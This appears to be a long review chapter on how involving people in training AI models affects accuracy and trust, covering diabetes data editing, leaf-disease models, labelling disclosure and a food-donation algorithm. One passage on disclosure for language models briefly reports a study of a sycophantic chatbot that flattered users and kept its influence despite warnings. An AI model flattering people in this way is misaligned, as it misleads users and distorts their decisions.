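A better test of subjectivity would keep the task the same and change only how subjective it seems. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that a task's perceived objectivity can be changed, and that people trust and use an algorithm more when its task seems more objective. Their result concerns willingness to use algorithms in general, so it does not contradict the claim that objective corrections lower trust.

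Researchers could give all participants the same textbook extracts, telling half of them that experts had agreed on the five best words and the other half that the choice was a matter of opinion. Within each half, some people would correct the program's word lists and others would only judge them, with no promise that the program would learn. Afterwards, everyone would say how many mistakes they remembered. If correcting lowered trust only when the task seemed objective, and by as much as it did in 2020, the experiment would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three experiments of 2026 had 345 people in total.

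## Doctors and nurses who edit the training data

Judging whether skinfold thickness helps to predict diabetes takes some medical knowledge. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 healthcare workers to apply such knowledge to the records used to train a model to predict type 2 diabetes. Those who edited the records by hand ended up with more accurate models than those who approved automatic corrections, though it is less certain that their models were better for patients.

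### Ten minutes to improve a diabetes model

The records are all from women, and each contains eight items, including blood glucose, blood pressure, insulin, age and number of pregnancies. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same editing screens, describes the dataset as covering 768 women over 21 from the Pima, a Native American people. The researchers chose the dataset because it is flawed. Many measurements are zero where zero makes no sense, and women without diabetes far outnumber those with it.

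All participants saw a dashboard with the rules the model seemed to follow, the risk factors that influenced it most, the spread of each measurement and a score for the quality of the data. The 37 people in the manual group could remove a variable or set upper and lower limits for it with sliders. A nurse might drop skinfold thickness, exclude everyone with a blood pressure below 40 and retrain the model.

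The 37 people in the automated group saw a list of faults in the data, with an estimate of how much harm each one did and charts of the data before and after correction. They chose which faults the program should correct, but could not change variables or records themselves. To correct the shortage of records of women with diabetes, for example, such a program can create artificial records that resemble the real ones.

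Everyone had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly.

| | Manual group | Automated group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who improved on the starting accuracy | 84% | 67% | Not reported |
| Average success rate per attempt | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Mouse clicks | More | Fewer | < 0.001 |
| Time with the mouse over the controls | No significant difference | | 0.41 |
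| Number of times they retrained the model | No significant difference | | 0.296 |

The manual group's final models were also significantly more accurate (U = 1,054, p < 0.001). U compares each of the 37 people in one group with each of the 37 in the other. The person who edited by hand had the more accurate model in about 77% of these 1,369 pairs, counting ties as half.

Three of the p-values in the table appear to be one-sided, meaning they test for a difference in only one direction. The difference in success rates is still significant if its p-value is doubled from 0.005 to 0.01 to make the test two-sided. Both groups had ten minutes, so editing by hand achieved more per minute, although it took more clicks.

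The share of people who improved the model is a generous measure, because it counts a tiny gain the same as a large one and because people could try several edits and keep the best. If each edit were as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, someone who tried four would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that raised it. Trying several edits could have helped both groups, but perhaps the manual group more, since sliders allow a wider range of edits than a fixed list of corrections. A fairer test would measure accuracy on patients whose records weren't used to choose the edits.

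The dashboard probably mattered too. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' earlier study, 16 of the 18 people who saw explanations of both the data and the model improved its accuracy, compared with half of the other 52. They also reported a heavier workload. Everyone in the 2025 study saw both kinds of explanation, so its results may not apply to experts who have only a spreadsheet.

The participants also don't represent healthcare workers in general. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Some were still in training, 60 of the 74 were in their twenties, and 53 had five years' experience or less. All had cared for diabetic patients, but none were editing a model that their own patients would depend on.

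### Why the result does not show that trust was equal

Participants rated their trust in the system before and after editing. Trust rose slightly in both groups, with no significant difference in the change between groups (U = 672, p = 0.896). Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that editing by hand improves the model "while maintaining trust", but this test is not enough to establish that.

The person from the manual group had the larger rise in trust in about 49% of the pairs, close to an even split. But with only 37 people in each group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 36% and 62%. The top of that range is almost as large as the effect in the 2020 face-detector experiment. The p-value of 0.896 is not the probability that the two methods affected trust equally.

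To show that trust was equal for practical purposes, researchers would set the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole range of plausible values lies within that limit. If the limit were five percentage points either side of 50%, they would need at least 250 people in each group. Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither such a test nor a margin of error for trust.

People who edited by hand scored significantly better after the task than before it on questions about how the system worked (p = 0.019), while the automated group's improvement was not significant (p = 0.093). Gelman's warning applies here, because comparing the two groups directly showed no significant difference (p = 0.68). The researchers also asked people how well they thought they understood the system, and reported U = 263 with p = 0.09. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a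 U that low would be highly significant for groups of this size.

The manual group had more accurate models, so well-calibrated trust would have risen more in that group than in the automated one. The correlation between a person's trust and the accuracy of their model was weak and not statistically significant in either group (0.21 for the manual group and 0.05 for the automated one). Some people who edited by hand became more confident because they could see what their changes did. Others worried about their own power, and one wrote that "there is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly".

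### How a better score can hide a worse model

That participant had a point. Removing records that are difficult to predict can raise the accuracy on the screen while making the model worse for some patients. Suppose a developer keeps 200 patients for testing, 20 of whom are over 60. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes the pattern harder to learn, so a nurse excludes them from the training data:

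| | Correct for patients up to 60 | Correct for patients over 60 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 144 of 180 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| After the edit | 153 of 180 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |

These numbers are invented, but an edit like this would have counted as a success in the study. The model now does no better than chance for older patients, and the nurse sees only that accuracy rose 2.5 points. The result is even more misleading if the same slider removes older patients from the test, because the original model would then score 80% instead of 79% without any change to it.

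Removing obvious errors can have the same effect. A zero for insulin probably means that nobody measured it. Excluding those women makes the data cleaner, but women who never had the test may differ from those who did. A clinic that uses the model will also have patients without a test result. Experts also disagree about what is relevant, so the model depends partly on who edits the data. One participant in the earlier study said that some specialists might consider insulin important but that nurses do not.

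Accuracy is a poor goal for a medical test. If a third of the women have diabetes, a model that predicts everyone is healthy is right two-thirds of the time but misses everyone who needs treatment. A participant told to maximise accuracy had no reason to check for this. The dataset also contains no men, so editing it could not have shown how the model would work for them.

Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that experts with direct control may introduce bias, and want AI specialists to check the experts' edits. They recommend keeping a history of changes that users can reverse, and having a group of experts approve each change. In their earlier study, they suggested a warning when an edit removes a large share of the records. Group approval would help with accountability, because anyone who wanted to exclude a group of patients would have to justify it to colleagues who could refuse.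 But a panel that looked only at overall accuracy would probably have approved the nurse's edit. The panel would also need to see the results for each group of patients separately.

Experts can also help by adding data. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) studied systems that generate extra records for underrepresented groups, with domain experts helping to decide what to generate. This reduced the bias caused by the shortage of records without making the model less accurate. In the example, experts could help generate more records for older patients.

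### Correcting a model's reasons

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from records that contain no errors. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise a fungal disease in sugar beet from images of small discs cut from the leaves. The images recorded many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary photograph. The model was right 99% of the time, which made the researchers suspicious because the task is difficult and many infected leaves had no visible symptoms.

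The researchers produced heatmaps of the parts of each image that had influenced the model most. For infected beet leaves, the model relied on the jelly under the leaf, not the leaf itself. The jelly under infected leaves reflected light differently, so it was a reliable clue in the laboratory, but it would be absent in a field. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" error, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.

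Correcting the answers would have been useless, since nearly all of them were right. A biologist instead judged that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers marked the background in every training image and changed what the model was trained to minimise:

Loss = error in the answers + λ × (influence of the background)²

The influence of the background is how much the model's output would change if the background features changed slightly, and λ sets how heavily the square of this influence counts in the loss. With a λ of 20, an influence of 0.3 adds 1.8 to the loss, while an influence of 0.1 adds only 0.2, so training pushes the model to rely on the leaf. The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the model's weights small.

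The researchers then tested both versions on the original images and on images in which they had replaced the background with a uniform value:

| Test images | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

These figures give healthy and infected leaves equal weight, so 50% is no better than guessing. A developer who looked only at the first row would have rejected the correction because it lowered the score by four points. The other rows show that the uncorrected model relied on a clue that would be absent outside the laboratory. The score was misleading in the diabetes example too, but there it rose even though the model had become worse.

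Another method works with any kind of model. The expert marks the misleading part of an example, and the program adds copies of the example with that part randomized and the answer unchanged, so the model learns to ignore that part. Schramowski and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert on pictures of clothing that had misleading patches in the corners. Adding one altered copy per picture raised accuracy on new pictures from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

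Both methods depend on a heatmap or similar explanation that accurately shows what the model is doing, which is hard to guarantee. They also depend on the expert being right, and experts often find it easier to identify wrong reasons than right ones. Even a biologist, for example, may not know what distinguishes an infected leaf before the spots appear. The correction can also fail. When the researchers used ordinary colour images, the model never completely stopped using the background.

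Schramowski and colleagues also studied how seeing an AI's reasons affects people's trust in it. They showed 106 people 30 black-and-white images, each made of nine squares. A simulated AI had to sort the images by whether both top corners were white, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 70% and then 100%. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second group also saw red dots on the squares it was supposedly using, and the dots settled on the two top corners. A third group saw the dots settle on the top middle and top right squares, as if the AI had learned a rule that would fail on an image with white top corners and a black square between them.

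In the first two groups, people became more convinced that the AI had learned the right rule as its answers improved. In the third, they did not become significantly more convinced, even though the AI got the last ten images right. Overall trust was also lower in the third group than among people who saw correct reasons (p = 0.0003) or no reasons (p = 0.0016). This is a good sign for calibrated trust, because people noticed a fault that the score did not reveal. But the participants only watched, so the experiment does not show whether correcting a model's reasons makes people trust it more.

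In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, Geißler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) let users influence how a model organises what it has learned. The program displays each training example as a dot on a map, with examples that the model treats as similar close together. The user pauses training and drags dots or whole groups apart, and the program then rewards the model for matching the new arrangement. Participants' models were more accurate than models trained the ordinary way, and needed less training. Geißler and colleagues warn that the model is trained on the user's intuition as if it were fact, so one person's mistaken idea of what belongs together can become part of the model.

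### How much expert time these methods take

Expert time is expensive, which is why Hamarneh (2025) recommends active learning to radiologists who want to train models with fewer labels. Most measurements of this time come from segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour in a scan. An expert can draw the outline from scratch or correct one drawn by a model, and the model can learn from the corrections.

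*Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) reports that a medical student took 25.3 seconds to outline a lung nodule by hand and 17.5 seconds with a model's help. Overlap with the reference outline also rose from 84.2% to 85.2%, where 100% is a perfect match. At that rate, the student would save a little over two hours on 1,000 nodules. The study included only one medical student. In *Tuning vision foundation models for rectal cancer segmentation from CT scans*, novice doctors generally took longer than experienced ones, and their times varied more.

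In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) warns against treating time savings late in training as savings for the whole session. The paper reviews a study in which one doctor outlined 933 hearts while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, a saving of 71%. But the model was not that good at the start. If a doctor outlines 100 hearts, and the first 50 take as long as they would by hand while the rest each save 71%, the saving over the whole job is only about 36%.

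Saving time does not always save money. In XpertLoop, a 2026 system that Sporring also reviews, correcting a model's outlines cut the time by up to 90% for kidneys and 48% for tumours. Yet the estimated saving for tumours was only $5.63 per examination, with a plausible range from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09.

Quick or accurate work on one image may also do little to improve the model's results on the next. In a comparison Sporring describes, five people used two tools to outline clusters of cells, averaging 0.7 seconds per object with each. One tool gave slightly worse outlines on the images people were working on (0.72 against 0.76 on a scale up to 1), but did better on new images (0.51 against 0.42).

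Experts may use their time better by reviewing examples where a model and a less experienced labeller disagree. In *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations*, a trainee labelled protein tangles in brain tissue, and an expert then reviewed every place where the model had found a tangle and the trainee had not. The expert added 280 labels, about 19% more, and the retrained model performed about 8% better. This method cannot find tangles that both the model and the trainee missed.

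Labelling training data can also benefit the people who do it. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025) describes a programme in which trainees labelled brain tumours alongside senior doctors. The trainees' average rating of their own familiarity with the software rose from 6 to 8.9. A hospital that measured only the improvement in the model's accuracy would miss this benefit.

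Many studies count clicks instead of time, which leaves out much of the work. The omitted work includes searching for errors, moving through the scan, adjusting the contrast and switching attention between tasks, according to *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026). In one experiment that Sporring cites, people took about four seconds just to look at an outline and decide that it needed no correction. The extra clicks in the diabetes study are therefore only a rough guide to how much harder the manual group worked.

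A doctor may also work quickly because they have accepted a model's mistake. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* proposes giving clinicians some deliberately flawed suggestions and recording whether they correct them. A doctor who corrects ten good outlines in two minutes has saved time, but if they also approve an outline that misses half a tumour, they have not examined it properly.

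## Telling users who labelled the data

The doctors and nurses who edited the diabetes data could see what went into the model. Most people take no part in training the AI systems they use and know only what the developer tells them about the training. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested how seeing a sample of the labels affects users' trust. Seeing accurate labels made people trust the system more, and some of that extra trust remained after they watched it fail on Black faces.

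### What the participants saw

Chen and Sundar analysed answers from 430 people who tried Emotion Reader AI, a website that supposedly recognised the emotion on a face. The site used no AI, and the researchers had prepared all the results themselves. They told participants that more than 500 volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 photographs to train the system.

The experiment had three stages, with people assigned at random in each:

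1. Participants learned who did the labelling. One group watched a video of another person labelling faces, and a second saw a labelling page that was not yet working. A third group had to label three faces themselves, and the researchers invited a fourth group to do the same but allowed them to skip it.
2. Participants saw a sample of happy and sad faces with their labels. Either all the labels were right or half were wrong. They then rated how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable the training data were.
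3. Some participants saw the system's results for two white and two Black people. The unbiased system got all four right, while the biased one got both white people right and both Black people wrong. The remaining participants saw no results.

At the end, participants answered questions about three kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its advice.

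### Which kinds of trust survived a biased result

Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the data by 3.15 points, from roughly 2.5 to 5.6 out of 7. The contrast was extreme because the inaccurate labels were right for only half the faces, as random labelling would be with two emotions to choose from. Chen and Sundar don't know whether 90% accurate labels would have reassured people.

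They then estimated how much of this gain carried over into trust. Each extra point of credibility went with 0.21 points more cognitive trust, 0.46 points more affective trust and 0.63 points more behavioural trust. Multiplying by 3.15 gives gains of about 0.7, 1.5 and 2 points. But the gains also depended on what people saw the system do. These are the figures for participants who had watched somebody else label the faces:

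| Gain from accurate labels, through credibility | No results | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Affective trust | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Behavioural trust | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |

All the gains except the 0.04 are statistically significant. Among people who found the data highly credible, cognitive trust was about 5.8 after unbiased results and 3.7 after biased ones. Among people who found the data least credible, trust was 3.5 after biased results, so how credible people found the data made little difference when the results were biased.

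The other two kinds of trust still depended on the labels. People who thought the data was credible felt closer to the biased system, and were more willing to follow its advice, than people who did not. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* also reports that emotional connection and the desire to use the system did not fall after biased results. The published figures don't establish this, because they give the level of trust after each kind of result only for cognitive trust. For the other two kinds, they give only the gain from credible data.

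Chen and Sundar warn of overtrust, and the term fits people who become more willing to follow a system that has just failed on every Black face they saw. But across the whole experiment, affective trust averaged 2.6 and behavioural trust 3.1, both below the neutral point of 4. Accurate labels may have made many people less distrustful without making them trust the system blindly.

The questions may also partly explain the different results for cognitive trust. Chen and Sundar dropped seven of the 12 questions for statistical reasons, and the remaining five were all negatively worded. The scale therefore measures a lack of suspicion more than confidence, and racially biased results are an obvious reason for suspicion.

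### Labelling some faces oneself

Chen and Sundar found no significant sign that people thought better of the data if they had helped to label it, although they had expected this. When people saw no results, accurate labels raised cognitive trust by 1.35 points for those who watched the video, 1.40 for those who had to label, and 1.61 for those who could have declined. The gain was highest, at 1.76, for people who saw the page that was not working.

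The comparison between compulsory and voluntary labelling failed because everyone who could have skipped the task did it, and 96% of them thought they had to. The remaining comparison is between about 217 people who labelled faces and 213 who did not. Chen and Sundar suspect that the labels in the sample were so clearly good or bad that other factors could have little effect. The contribution was also tiny, at three photographs out of nearly 10,000. Participants heard that their labels would reach the system in about an hour, by which time most of them would have finished the questionnaire.

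An earlier, much smaller study found more enthusiasm. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (2021), 35 people compared five AI agents, and 51% most trusted the one for which they had actively labelled data with high precision. That agent combined personal involvement with good labels, so involvement alone may not explain its popularity. Labelling beforehand also differs from correcting a system's mistakes, which lowered trust in the 2020 face-detector experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues.

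### Diverse labellers and requests for feedback

A developer can describe the labellers as well as their work. Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, varied whether 597 participants saw signs of racial diversity in the training data, whether they saw such signs in the labellers' backgrounds, whether the system's results were biased, and whether the system invited feedback.

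People expected a fairer system and trusted it more when they saw signs of diversity in either the data or the labellers. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut, in which people who see a varied group assume the system will represent everyone. That assumption is reasonable but can easily be wrong. In the hiring example, labellers of every background would have rejected the same carers if they had followed the same instruction. The 2023 paper also cites Chen's dissertation, on which the 2024 article is based, as evidence that people who expect fairness trust a system more even after seeing biased results.

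Inviting users to give feedback had mixed effects. It gave them a greater sense of control, which was associated with higher behavioural trust. But in Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen says the invitation did not significantly change behavioural trust in the biased system, where she had expected it to help most. People invited to give feedback on the unbiased system were less willing to use it in future. This effect appeared mainly among white participants, who seem to have taken the invitation as a sign that the system was less useful.

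These findings are compatible if a sense of control raises trust while doubts about the product lower it. Smith-Renner and colleagues saw something similar when they asked for detailed feedback on a good email sorter without explaining how it worked. However, a developer who protects trust by not asking for feedback loses reports of faults they have not noticed.

### Saying that people trained or checked a model

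The simplest disclosure is a sentence saying that people were involved. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate descriptions of AI used to plan meals or decide prison sentences. In some descriptions a team of data scientists had created the model, and in others software had built it automatically.

Models built by data scientists scored 2.3 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.1 for models built automatically. The difference appeared only when the AI made the decision alone, not when a chef or judge had the final say. Ashoori and Weisz conclude that people want a human somewhere in the process, either in training or at the decision. But they note that automatic methods can produce models as good as those built by data scientists, so the preference for a human trainer may not be well calibrated.

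Promising information about training and testing had a larger effect, raising trustworthiness from 2.0 to 2.4. The descriptions told participants that details of the data and the model's accuracy would be available, but participants never saw those details. A company could therefore gain trust by promising documentation that turns out to be damning, if few users read it.

More recent evidence from medicine concerns people who check a system's results, not people who train it. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and asked which device they would trust more and which they would use. Each piece of information changed the chance that a patient would choose a device by this many percentage points:

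| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| The patient's health care provider verifies the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| The device improves on usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Medical experts endorse the device | 7.3 | 9.0 |

A less accurate device that promised a human check would attract about as many patients as a highly accurate one without that promise, although the comparison depends on which accuracy figures the researchers chose. The promise also raised by 60% the odds that patients would give the label's information a higher trustworthiness rating. Trust rose most among patients aged 55 or over, by 23.4 points.

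Relying on a provider's check makes sense if the provider has the time and skill to catch errors. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of research on medical AI, found 16 articles that linked trust to validation by a person or professional. But in *Ties of Trust* (2025), a few participants gave lower accuracy ratings to results that data journalists had checked than to results from ChatGPT alone.

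### Disclosure about language models

Recent experiments with language models have tested other kinds of disclosure. These changed what people said about a model more reliably than what they did. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a model's answers to evidence in scholarly papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not fall significantly (p = 0.313). The study was too small to rule out a modest change in reliance.

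*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap. People discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, and some saw a warning about the flattery or its effects. The warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the chatbot's influence, and people felt just as well understood by it. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI did not significantly change people's opinions of it.

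Disclosure can also make users trust an AI too much. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 752 people made decisions using an AI's recommendations and relevant information of their own. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them agree with its recommendations more often and use their own knowledge less.

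None of these experiments told users who had trained the language model, so they are only indirect evidence about disclosing human raters. They are still a reason for caution about the 2023 results, because Chen and Sundar measured behavioural trust with a questionnaire and never had participants decide whether to follow the system's advice.

Users would also find a sample of labels harder to interpret if it came from a chatbot's training data than if it came from that of a program that recognises smiles. Chen and Sundar expect their method to work poorly where people dispute the right label, as with hate speech. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers, such as those who trained InstructGPT, can also disagree about which answer is better.

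### How accurate labels can hide a poor system

Labels can be accurate even when the dataset is badly skewed. Suppose a developer collects 100 happy faces, 95 of them white, and 100 sad faces, 95 of them Black, and people label every face correctly. A model that classifies faces by skin colour alone will be right about 190 of the 200, or 95%, but it will classify every smiling Black person as sad. The developer could still truthfully tell users that people had labelled all the data correctly.

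*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) tested whether people notice racial bias in training data. Across three experiments with 769 participants, the researchers showed people data in which, for example, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, or all the faces were white. Most people noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely to notice it, particularly when the data used Black people to represent unhappiness. Most participants noticed bias only when they saw the system make biased mistakes.

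Samples can also mislead in simpler ways. If 90% of a dataset's labels are right, a random sample of ten will contain no errors about 35% of the time. A company that picks the examples itself can show a perfect sample every time. A company with bad labels has little reason to show any examples unless the law or a customer requires it.

### Disclosure that makes people think

Sundar argues that designs should "inform users and make them think" instead of persuading them to trust a system blindly. Chen adds that companies have an ethical duty to show how people labelled the data so that users can judge its quality. In their 2023 paper, they suggest letting users of a biased system inspect the criteria behind its decisions and change them if necessary.

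But the same paper also advises designers to include features that "tout the credibility of the labeled data", and it presents a sample of labels as a way to increase trust. A company could follow that advice without making users think. Even users who do examine a sample carefully can miss what is wrong with it, as the 2025 experiments showed.

Because people notice bias more easily in a system's results, developers should show those results alongside the labels. Four faces are not enough, because a system that misread a quarter of all faces regardless of race would still get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong about 3.5% of the time. Error rates for each group, from a large test on faces kept out of training, would give users a much better reason to trust the system or avoid it.

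## Stakeholders who design a food-donation algorithm

Participants in Chen and Sundar's experiments learned who had labelled the data but had no say in what the system was for. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people connected with a food charity design the rule for sharing out its donations. Most of them came to trust both the rule and the charity more, although the people who eat the food took no part.

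### What the charity needed to decide

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that would otherwise go to waste. A grocery shop or other donor calls the charity, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

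The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers' time and spread the food more fairly. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas may get less. No calculation can settle how many extra minutes a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

Lee and colleagues put this question to 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

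### How each person trained a model

1. From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area, the number of people it serves and the time since its last donation.
2. Each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and choosing which should get a donation.
3. A program fitted a model to these choices.
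4. In another session of about an hour, participants wrote a scoring rule of their own, giving points for each factor. Thirteen then answered 50 to 100 more comparisons to retrain the fitted model.
5. In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, a researcher showed them graphs of both models, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose the model that represented them better.

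The fitted model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1, and a volunteer's choices produce weights of −2 for travel time, 1.5 for poverty and 1 for the time since the last donation. A pantry with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 scores −1 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A shelter with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 scores −0.4 + 0.45 + 0.9 = 0.95, so the model ranks the shelter higher.

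People don't choose consistently, so the program treats each score as the middle of a bell curve. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the shelter's lead of 0.25 means the volunteer would choose the shelter about 57% of the time. Once fitted, the model can rank every recipient the charity has, so nobody has to compare all 72,010 possible pairs of 380 recipients.

Of the fifteen people who reached the last step, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models matched participants' answers 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, but individual results varied widely. One volunteer's fitted model matched only 56% of the volunteer's answers, barely better than chance. A man from a shelter chose his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from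 principles, and he trusted his principles more than his answers.

His choice raises a problem for any system that learns from comparisons, including chatbots that learn from paid raters, because the method can change the opinion it is supposed to record. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. A charity that wants to change its habits might prefer the model based on her rule.

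The other eight participants left after the early sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. Their models still voted in the final algorithm, so about a third of the voting models represented people who had never checked them.

### How the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients. A method called the Borda count then combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three models rank a pantry, a shelter and an after-school club:

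| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| Volunteer | Club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipient organisation | Shelter | Pantry | Club |

The shelter gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the club 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The shelter wins because nobody ranked it last. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie, since each was ranked first once.

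All but one participant thought some groups' votes should count for more than others'. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors thought their own votes should count least, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

These weights can change the result. If each model in the example carries its whole group's votes, the pantry gets 2 × 46 + 0 × 19 + 1 × 24 = 116 points and the shelter gets 46 + 19 + 48 = 113, so the pantry, the employee's first choice, wins. In the real algorithm, one employee's model counted about as much as five recipient organisations' models combined. The participants agreed to this because the staff knew the whole operation, but the weighting also gave the most votes to the people whose habits the charity wanted to change.

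After the vote, a dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, with their scores and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked this. One employee pointed out that a computer would never have information such as which recipient makes peach pies.

### Effects on fairness and distance

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018, and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

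| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations per recipient (median) | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Poverty rate in the recipient's area (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Distance per donation (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The algorithm spread the food much more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas. Drives were also slightly shorter, although the charity had feared that fairness would make them longer.

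The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each recipient could handle, but not for all the constraints that dispatchers face. It also assumed that the top-ranked recipient always got the food, whereas a busy dispatcher might keep picking familiar recipients from the list of 12. When Lee and colleagues published their results, the charity had not yet used the algorithm for real donations.

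The table also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which is even more equal, so a computer can spread donations evenly without asking anyone. To measure what the participants added, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm that used the same factors but with weights the researchers chose. Participation did give the charity a defensible answer to a question about values. It also showed that the staff were wrong to assume volunteers cared most about short drives, since some volunteers gave need just as much weight.

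The 15 people who finished spent four to four and a half hours each in the main sessions, not counting any comparisons they answered between sessions. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour, or about $45 a person, because the participants were also supplying research data. Most of the cost was probably the researchers' time, since the paper has 11 authors and the work took a year.

### Why being heard might build trust

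Psychologists had reason to expect that taking part would make people trust the result. In a 1995 experiment with 20 management teams, Audrey Korsgaard, David Schweiger and Harry Sapienza found that when leaders showed they had considered their team's suggestions, team members tended to see the decision as fairer, feel more committed to it and trust the leader more. People also tend to judge a procedure as fairer if they can express an opinion, which psychologists call the voice effect. Kees van den Bos, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke showed in 1996 that this effect depends partly on what people expect. Someone who expects a say and is then ignored may therefore feel worse treated than someone who never expected one.

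These studies examined how people treat each other, and the effect may not carry over to machines. Honeycutt and colleagues expected the same effect when people corrected a face detector, but found that correcting it lowered trust. The food charity's participants, however, knew the organisation they were dealing with and could see how their group had ranked each recipient.

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups had increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. Eight felt more positive or sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. Four felt more motivated to be involved. One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help at all, trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well his models predicted his answers.

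Another volunteer lost trust in the charity because she gave great weight to poverty, income and access to food, and the graphs showed that the staff gave these factors much less. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she could not tell whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had. Her reaction was arguably the best calibrated of all, because she learned something true about the staff's priorities and adjusted her trust in them, while keeping a separate opinion of the algorithm.

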